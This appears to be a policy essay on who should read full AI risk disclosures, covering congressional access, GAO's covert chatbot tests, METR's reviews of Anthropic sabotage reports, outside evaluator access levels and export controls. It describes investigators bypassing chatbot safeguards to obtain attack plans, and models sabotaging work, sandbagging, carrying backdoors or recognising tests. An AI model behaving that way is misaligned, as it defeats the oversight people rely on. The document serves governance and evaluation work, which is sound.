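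The Senate intelligence committee compared the classified estimate with the public white paper in its July 2004 report on prewar intelligence. The estimate introduced many of its claims with phrases such as "we judge". The white paper dropped many of these phrases, which made opinions read like facts. The committee concluded that this had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. The estimate also recorded that the Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Readers of the white paper learned only that some unnamed specialists disagreed.

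Any member could therefore have seen the caveats by reading the estimate in a secure room, but few seem to have done so. In April 2004 the *Washington Post*, citing aides who guarded the document, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past its five-page summary.

Bob Graham, the committee's chair, did read it, and he voted against the war. He also pressed to make more of the material public. On 7 October the CIA director, George Tenet, released a letter that included the agencies' view that Iraq seemed, for now, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. So one informed reader with some authority could get a caveat published within days, though not in time to change the result.

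The same 2004 report found that most of the estimate's key judgements were either overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. The full version contained the doubts, but even a careful member would have needed the raw reports behind it, and people able to assess them, to see how bad the evidence was. In the pathogen case, this is an argument for giving a committee's technical staff the scores and the trial's design along with the developer's conclusions, and for putting any dissent on the first page, since many members will stop reading there.

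### Leaks, expertise and silence

Opponents of admitting legislators worry first about leaks. A member can gain votes or attention by revealing something alarming, and faces less risk of punishment than an official. According to Roll Call's *When it comes to security clearances, rules for others don’t apply* (2021), the House's maximum penalty is expulsion, which takes a two-thirds vote. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing.

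Senator Mark Warner's remarks about Mythos are a smaller example of the problem. In May he told Politico that General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, had briefed him and the Senate intelligence committee's chair on the model, but he gave no details, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). At an open hearing on 11 June, Warner said, citing Rudd, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Twelve days later, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reported a narrower account from an unnamed official, who confirmed that Mythos had found certain weaknesses within hours but said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

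Warner revealed no method, so he told attackers little except that the systems had flaws. His imprecision may have been a bigger problem than the leak, because finding a weakness is different from breaking in, and a technical aide could have told him to say which he meant. On the other hand, the public might never have heard of the test without him, and the official who corrected him was also talking to the press about secret work.

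Cleared technical staff are the obvious remedy for a member's lack of expertise, but there are few positions for them. A member whose two cleared aides cover everything from China to nuclear weapons is unlikely to assign one to biology and machine learning. Committees have more positions, so their chairs would decide whether to hire technical staff. One biologist and one specialist in testing models, shared by several committees, would probably help more than another round of demonstrations.

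Even a well-advised member may have trouble using what they learn. In 2006 Representative Jane Harman complained that members of the Gang of Eight "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss a briefing with committee colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*, drawing on Congressional Research Service work, suggests that the bar on consulting colleagues is more a convention than a rule. Leaders could therefore partly relax it without a new law, if the executive didn't respond by telling them less.

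Supporters of restricted briefings reply that members can take their concerns to the president or withhold a programme's funding. Withholding funding stops a covert operation, but it works badly for AI because the developer is a private company and the main budget Congress could cut belongs to the centre that tests its models. A member who wants a law instead must persuade hundreds of colleagues, and she may not be free to tell them her reasons.

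### Congress's own investigators

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and investigates on behalf of Congress, so Congress doesn't have to rely on what developers and agencies choose to show it. Some GAO staff can hold clearances. GAO can also explain the technology to members who don't know it. Its *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), for example, briefly explains how attackers bypass safeguards.

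In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat. MeriTalk reported that they randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, deleted information or suspended accounts, but the investigators bypassed them using common techniques. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that each platform then generated an attack plan in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and found them largely viable.

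GAO published the scenarios, the time taken and the general form of each attack. It withheld the prompts, the recipes and the methods for getting past the safeguards, and labeled the platforms only A to D in its detailed results. Critics could still find a serious weakness. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, and so couldn't measure how much the models had helped. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new. It believed the platforms had saved a would-be attacker weeks or months of work, but without a comparison group this is an estimate. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't rank the platforms.

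Some developers could examine more of the material than the public could. GAO's Kevin Walsh described discussing more than 300 prompts with one company. Its representatives classed about a third of the results as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something safer. OpenAI tried the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra and said the model refused the prompts that had earlier produced three responses violating its policies. The companies could therefore work on fixes while the methods remained unpublished.

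GAO's testing is a good model for part of a legislature's oversight work. GAO needed no permission from the White House or the developers to run its tests. But it used ordinary paid accounts and could not see the companies' internal evaluations or test models without safeguards. It published about half a year after testing, and by then all four companies said their products had improved. A legislature that wanted to check the pathogen finding before a model's release would have to get its investigators the full version of the disclosure, and much sooner.

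### The new Congress in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Individual members will qualify for secrets as before, and the small leadership groups already include both parties. The change will come through the committee chairs, who request clearances for staff, control much of what other members see, and can usually get subpoenas approved because their party controls the committee.

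Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and has promised an early hearing on AI risks. In the House, Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, hasn't ruled out a select panel on AI. The panel could bring scarce technical staff together, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. A new caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties plans to investigate AI incidents quickly, using its members' contacts in industry and intelligence. It has no subpoena power, so it will rely on what those contacts share voluntarily.

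Companies may also disclose less voluntarily if Congress investigates more. They briefed a committee that spoke of partnership with industry, and they may be more guarded with one that is preparing subpoenas. The administration will still decide what to classify. A law giving Congress the right to read full versions would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. The Democrats are well short of two-thirds in both.

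## The case for admitting independent researchers

Congress would have to pass a new law to create a right to read full versions, but a developer can choose to show one to an outside researcher at any time. Anthropic has repeatedly shared unpublished risk material with METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do without human help. METR's reviews are some of the best public evidence of what an independent reader adds and what a developer asks for in return.

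Independent researchers have skills that many agencies lack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes a young field of specialists. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and Irregular tests hacking ability. Universities employ many of the biologists who have watched students try work like the step in the pathogen trial and so could judge it.

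These researchers also have less reason than the developer to misstate the risk. A developer with a product to sell may understate a danger, or occasionally overstate one, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. A university biologist gains little from doing either. She still has biases, because alarming results attract attention and grants, and a nonprofit founded to study AI risk may be inclined to find it. But their biases differ from the developer's, and their reputations can suffer if other scientists show they were wrong.

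### Checking, repeating and defending

A researcher might want the full version in order to check the developer's reasoning, to repeat its tests or to design defences.

Someone checking the reasoning needs the whole argument, the results behind it and a person at the developer who will answer questions. In the pathogen case, she would want the scores for each step, the number of participants and an explanation of how the developer got from those numbers to a "high" rating. She doesn't need the prompts that beat the filter, and she may never need access to the model.

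Repeating the tests takes much more: the version of the model that the developer tested, the tasks, the techniques for drawing out the model's best performance, and time. A trial with human participants could take months to recruit for and run, so an outsider would more realistically rescore the existing transcripts or rerun the parts a computer can mark.

A researcher who designs defences needs to know which attacks worked and how the filters failed. The Frontier Model Forum would keep specific vulnerabilities in its private tier, so this researcher is asking for the most dangerous part of the disclosure. Only a few people need these details, and they could work on the developer's own computers. Under an all-or-nothing rule, researchers would probably get nothing, even those who could safely have checked the reasoning.

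### What each kind of access can reveal

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* classifies outside testers' access by what they can do with the model, what unpublished information they receive and how long they have. The main worry behind this classification is false negatives, dangerous abilities that the tests miss. In the pathogen case, a false negative would be a report that the model can't help with a step when it can.

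If testers can use only the public product, false negatives are likely. Its filters block dangerous questions, and usage limits may stop testers from asking often enough to get a reliable result. Testers also can't find problems before the product is released.

With black-box access, testers put questions to the model and read its answers, ideally before release. The developer can also let them switch off the filters, try a version without refusal training and read the model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning. They can then tell whether the model is refusing to answer or lacks the knowledge. But nobody can try every question, so the result depends heavily on how good the testers' questions are.

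Grey-box access lets testers see some of what happens inside the model and train it further on their own data. They might see, for example, that the model gave the correct next word a 20% chance even though it answered wrongly. Seeing these probabilities makes their estimates of the model's abilities more accurate than repeated questioning would, and further training can reveal an ability that questions alone missed.

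White-box access lets testers read and change the model's internal workings. It offers the best chance of finding a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves) or sandbagging (deliberately poor performance in a test). Researchers have shown its value on models that anyone can download. When the paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model.

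The paper combines these kinds of access into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Unpublished information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training data and internal tests, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also tool settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability |
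| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports, transcripts and the prompts used to attack the safeguards | More than 20 working days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

A tester at AL1 will probably find only obvious weaknesses. At AL2 she can design her own tests and try the safeguards under more realistic conditions, and at AL3 she can check whether the developer's internal results are misleading.

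The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Evaluators often get less. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough time to run ready-made tests but rarely to design new ones or rerun a test that broke. Extra documents are little use to testers who have no time to read them. Documents also don't replace access to the model, because a backdoor may be very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for someone who has the whole training dataset.

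Only AL3 includes full internal test reports, which are the closest equivalent here to the full version of a disclosure. This makes sense for a tester trying to find everything, but seems too strict for someone only checking the argument, since reading a report doesn't require access to the model's internals. However, the paper allows developers to mix levels, so a biologist could get AL3 documents without any access to the model.

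### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The RUSI paper examines the risks of giving outsiders access. Hurel and colleagues ran three online workshops between October and December 2025 on these risks, how they vary with the type of access, and how to reduce them. Engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts took part, some of them from AI developers. Including individual consultations, the project drew on 39 experts, some of whom reviewed drafts in early 2026. The paper covers only closed models and evaluators outside government.

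The resulting matrix sets types of access against types of risk. A rating is high if the attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Three of the access types show the range:

| Risk | Questioning the model | Changing its internals | Reading evaluation data and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Medium | N/A |
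| Working out how to rebuild it | Low | N/A | Medium |
| Tampering with it | N/A | High | Low |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | High | Medium |
| Use in a real attack | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium | High |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the project | Medium | High | N/A |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, while querying it and reading evaluation results carry the lowest overall risk. This supports admitting researchers who only want to read. The main danger is that they misplace the material, and ordinary security can do a lot to prevent that.

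The low rating for use in a real attack is less convincing for the pathogen finding. It may suit a table of benchmark scores, but not the per-step scores or the prompts that got past the filter. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect people to adapt them to context, so a biology file probably needs its own row.

They also propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards for each risk. The developer handles the technical ones, such as logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys and computing environments that block data export. The developer and evaluator share most of the others, which include screening staff, training them in security and checking that every account is closed when a project ends. Contracts would require evaluators to report any newly discovered dangerous ability to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and would protect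 good-faith researchers from legal liability.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes reports arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models is very low. METR checks whether the argument holds, which is a narrower job than building its own case. This arrangement began with a pilot in 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

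The next review concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions the model might take on its own initiative, such as hiding flaws in safety research. Anthropic published the public version of its report on 10 February 2026, and METR began its review the next day. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small team received the unredacted text and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft of its review two weeks later.

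The public version had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR broadly accepted the labels, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive without containing any intellectual property. It thought publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could safely have published some information from one of them.

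The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, and Anthropic's answers to its questions seem to have mattered more. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention, but it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Someone who had only the unredacted text would not have learned what Anthropic told METR, so being able to ask questions may be more useful than being able to read the redacted passages.

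METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also discusses that survey, as part of examining the claim that Anthropic's models were not close to automating research. Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five didn't choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned privately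 that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its summary, METR describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one.

METR was well placed to judge the survey. It had learned from its randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity that people are poor judges of the effect on their own work. It also noticed that the survey's most sceptical option was "less than 50%", which covers both a 2% risk and a 45% risk.

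METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. That is a sensible way to judge a model already in use, but an unreleased model has no record of public use, so a reviewer of the pathogen finding would have to rely much more on the developer's evidence.

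METR did both reviews under a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the drafts before publication and could remove sensitive information, though METR could tell readers if Anthropic removed anything. METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and nothing was cut from the later review. Anthropic could also veto either review entirely. METR wants to end this veto and limit Anthropic's control to redactions.

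METR had two useful protections. While still reviewing a report, it could say so publicly, so people could have noticed if a veto kept the review from being published. It also published two versions of each review, one assessing Anthropic's report as first received and one accounting for corrections. METR (2026) recommends the version about the original report, which shows the problems METR found before Anthropic fixed them.

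### Anthropic's current rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The Trust is a body of trustees that elects some of the board's members. Anthropic gave it this power in April, along with the power to request an outside review. Reviewers comment on the company's reasoning, the level of risk and whether the redactions are reasonable.

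The policy requires an outside review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if so much has been removed that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether to agree with the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this description. If none of them has, employees who have read the full text and think it does can object.

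This second condition has a gap, because a company can leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything, and a rule based only on redactions might then require no outside reader. The research section that METR reviewed had no redactions to assess, yet it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey and internal monitoring.

The Trust could fill the gap by using its power to ask for a review. It had not done so for Anthropic's August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary that urged the trustees to request one next time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

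### A pilot with four developers

METR obtained better terms for a different project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. The companies let METR test internal models, see the models' chains of thought, and read unpublished evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report.

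Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, explains that each company could approve which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. This division seems right because it lets a developer protect secrets without letting it soften the conclusions. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the companies had been important to its conclusions. Readers who can't see the evidence therefore at least know whether any of it mattered to those conclusions.

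The pilot also shows that four competitors will open their files to the same outsider, which none of them would readily do for each other. However, it concerned the companies' own AI agents, so it doesn't show that they would be equally open about a finding that helps someone make a pathogen.

### Money, selection and a small circle

Sceptics of outside review often raise funding first. Few funders pay for this kind of work, and AI developers are among them. Google supported the RUSI project, for example, though the paper states that it doesn't necessarily represent Google's views. Anthropic's policy bars reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company. The same ban covers individual reviewers and their managers, who also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. But its minimum rules on conflicts don't mention past or future jobs at Anthropic, and a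 young evaluator might reasonably hope to work there.

The policy also warns against reviewers whose income, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, which still allows a lot of dependence. The usual reply is that reviewers rely above all on a reputation for candour, and that a nonprofit known for flattering developers would soon be no use to them either. This is plausible for an established group that publishes its criticisms, but less so for a new firm with one large client. Public or philanthropic money would help make both less dependent on developers.

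Selection is a harder problem than payment because it remains even when the reviewer is unpaid. A developer that chooses its own reviewer can avoid anyone likely to reach an unwelcome conclusion. METR's reviews are some evidence against this worry, since Anthropic invited METR back after the pilot and METR then called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was right every time or would not have asked a reviewer who was likely to disagree.

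Letting the Trust choose the reviewer, rather than just approve Anthropic's choice, would be an easy improvement. Trustees would still depend on the company for much of their information, but executives would no longer choose who reviews their work. A government institute could choose the reviewer for developers without such a trust.

The security objection has a precedent. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone posted the whole model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection, since Meta had not restricted access to the underlying files. A university department is also an easier target for a foreign intelligence service than a secure government building.

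Supporters reply that Meta's mistake was to hand over the files. A reviewer can lose or steal much less if she reads the document on the developer's own system, through an account that records what she opens and expires when she finishes. Supporters add that developers' own employees are a risk too, and US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. Neither reply deals with the risk that a reviewer will remember a dangerous prompt and repeat it. That risk is a good reason to leave such prompts out of her copy unless she is designing defences.

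Developers also tend to invite the same few groups. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, its sabotage report and part of its general risk report, and ran the project with four developers. Using the same reviewers has advantages, since METR's team could draw on unpublished information from its earlier work when it reviewed the research section, and a smaller circle makes a leak easier to trace. But a group that works for several rivals may unintentionally pass know-how between them, and readers who always work together may develop the same blind spots.

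Newcomers are at a disadvantage. Anthropic wants reviewers with significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities, which is hard to get without access. RUSI's proposed security assessments would be easier for an established organisation than for a lone academic. Hurel and colleagues themselves cite a warning from other researchers that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

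Foreign scholars may face a legal barrier as well. Anthropic's policy lets it redact material to comply with export controls, and the Commerce Department's June order barred foreign nationals from two of the company's models. A biologist in Nairobi might be the best person to judge how an outbreak would spread there but be unable to read the finding. One remedy is to share the safe parts, such as the trial's design and its statistics, with a wider group and restrict the rest to the small one.

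### Biology and cybersecurity

METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report, and says it lacks expertise in those fields and in cybersecurity. So METR, the most experienced outside reader of Anthropic's reports, could not have settled the pathogen question. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a model can automate AI research, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but fell short of that threshold could have a heavily redacted report and no outside reader.

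Developers have shared sensitive details of their safeguards, but mainly with governments. *Expanding External Access* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American testing institutes several versions of their filters, documented vulnerabilities, and information about how they built the safeguards. Anthropic planned its filters with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse particularly in mind, yet a university biologist has no comparable way to get such access.

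Developers seem somewhat more willing to involve private outsiders in cybersecurity, though the evidence is thin. For instance, Irregular has published a case study of how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 handled cryptographic challenges. Cybersecurity researchers also customarily report a flaw privately, wait for a repair and then publish. That custom doesn't work as well for a laboratory technique because nobody can repair it. An early report is therefore less useful to the developer, and a late leak could do the public more harm.

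This caution justifies a shorter list of readers for biology, but not an empty one. Anthropic could have added one or two biologists to review the sections that METR didn't review, and shown them the scores for each step without the prompts. Its policy already allows more than one reviewer.

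## The case for admitting foreign governments

An outside biologist could check the pathogen finding, but foreign governments would have to prepare for an outbreak, because most of the people it might reach live outside the developer's country. Hacking crosses borders even more easily. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

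To defend itself, a foreign government needs the same details as a health agency in the developer's own country. It also needs evidence to judge whether a warning from abroad is true, because preparing for an outbreak is expensive and the sender may have other motives or be mistaken, as the US was about Iraq's weapons. A ministry that hears only that an American developer rates a risk as "high" has very little evidence for judging the warning. If it also had the trial's design and scores, its own scientists could assess the risk.

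The developer's country may also benefit from admitting foreign governments. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign testing institutes does nothing to prepare the US for a global crisis, such as a financial crash caused with AI. Excluding them also weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in such a crisis.

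How much to share depends on which state is receiving it. Close intelligence allies, chiefly Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have exchanged secrets with the US for decades. Other friendly states, such as Japan and most EU members, can also protect secrets, but they have less experience exchanging them with the US, and some have their own AI companies. Rivals such as China would face the same outbreak, but might use the details for military purposes.

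### Thurnherr's framework for the institute network

The friendly states already have a forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US, but not China. They committed to sharing research, results of domestic tests and technical tools "as appropriate", a vague phrase that the US executive order also uses.

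In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) tried to make that phrase more precise. When information seems useful to share, an institute should ask whether it contains sensitive company secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. The institute shares the information if both answers are no. If either is yes, it withholds the information from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. It decides less clear cases individually. The last column below applies this to the pathogen trial.

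| Decision | Examples | Reasons | In the pathogen example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, definitions of AI incidents, testing software such as the British institute's Inspect | Other institutes can start testing sooner, and a leak would do little harm | General guidance on how to run such a trial |
| Case by case | Detailed test methods, risk forecasts, results of pre-release tests once the model is out | Other institutes could repeat and interpret the tests, but so could someone trying to draw out the dangerous ability | The scores by step, after release |
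| Withhold from the network | Test results before release, early access to the model, detailed reports of break-ins at developers, model weights | A leak could help competitors or thieves, and developers might stop cooperating | The scores by step, before release |

Thurnherr gives mostly practical reasons for sharing. If institutes agree on standards, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less to gain by moving to the country with the weakest rules. Institutes also avoid duplicating work, although Thurnherr warns that some duplication is healthy because several teams should check the same result. Sharing would also build trust between Britain and the US, which might help if they later needed to cooperate more closely.

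Her main reasons for withholding are the risk of leaks and the need to keep developers' goodwill. If a company thinks its information will end up abroad, it will give less to an institute that can't force it to share. Leaked test results can also point a hostile group towards a line of research it hadn't thought promising, which is an attention hazard.

The framework is a sensible default, but it suits the pathogen finding poorly. Foreign health agencies would benefit most from seeing the scores before release, while they could still prepare or object, and Thurnherr would withhold the scores from the network during that period. She accepts that goodwill would matter less if institutes could compel companies to share. She also judges each case by whether sharing serves Britain and the US, so a Kenyan health ministry's needs count mainly through the trust and research capacity those two countries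 would gain.

Thurnherr also assumed that Britain would be one of the countries deciding what to share, but in September 2026 Britain was asking to be admitted.

### What Britain gets as a favour

UK AISI is the best test of how admitting a close ally works. OpenAI and Anthropic have shared details of their filters with it and let it test models before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the institute was one of several groups that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

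The UK's AI Security Institute did not get Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September only to approved partners. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic gave no public reason. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. The administration had reversed this by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cites the *Telegraph*. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

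On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to be hard to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute cautioned that the models had no safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended.

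The British government could act on these findings before the public saw them. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister already had the findings when he made a statement on AI the day before publication. When the results came out, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and that they should disconnect any system that didn't need the internet. A hospital in Chile could follow the same advice, so admitting one capable foreign government can also help countries without access.

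However, Britain has no right to any of this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute can't compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. In September it also depended on Washington's goodwill. When a reporter asked how long the restored access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

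### What European law requires

The European Union has a stronger claim. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons. Developers can show the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission, that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and Meta declined, but developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

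Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and its results, the safeguards, any outside evaluators' reports, and why the developer thinks the risk is acceptable. It also includes random samples of test inputs and outputs. The signatory may redact information only if the national security laws that apply to it require this. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

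The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary only if, and as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and national security interests. They may ask only for data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings, and they may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A Japanese regulator could therefore, in principle, read part of a report shared by the Commission.

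This is much better than a favour, because the AI Office doesn't need an invitation and can seek fines from a developer that breaks the act. But the code's reporting duty begins only when a model goes on the EU market. If a developer offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1, the AI Office may have no report to read. The exception for national security law could be a bigger gap. If the US government classified the scores from the pathogen trial, an American developer could lawfully send the AI Office a report without them.

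### The export directive of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June shows how abruptly the US can cut off friendly countries. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

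The order made no exception for allies. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued because its developers in Canada could no longer use the models, according to SC Media UK. Foreign security teams that had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems also had to stop.

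On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities review and test its future models before release.

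The order restricted the use of models, and its reported terms didn't mention evaluation reports. Anthropic could presumably still have shared its test results with European officials, so the episode is weak evidence that Washington would stop a developer from sending the pathogen finding to an ally.

The Fable order is evidence of how little a foreign government may have to go on. Anthropic complained that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the problem only verbally. The company understood the problem to be a narrow method of getting past Fable's safeguards. It examined a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The government evidently thought the danger was worse. An ally trying to decide who was right had a ban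 and a company's denial, but no test results. Even two pages stating what the method unlocked and how often it worked would have helped, and officials could have left out the method itself.

### Foreign governments as trusted partners

No published rule specifies whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the US executive order. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that this was still unclear after the administration had finished the framework. The EU declined to comment and Britain didn't respond.

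The first partners were American. The exemption of 26 June let more than 100 US companies and agencies, including their foreign staff, use Mythos 5. A French engineer at one of the chosen companies could therefore use the model, but France's cybersecurity agency could not. Anthropic then began working with the government to admit international partners, but in September the first users of Mythos 5.1 were again all American, and the criteria for choosing them remained secret.

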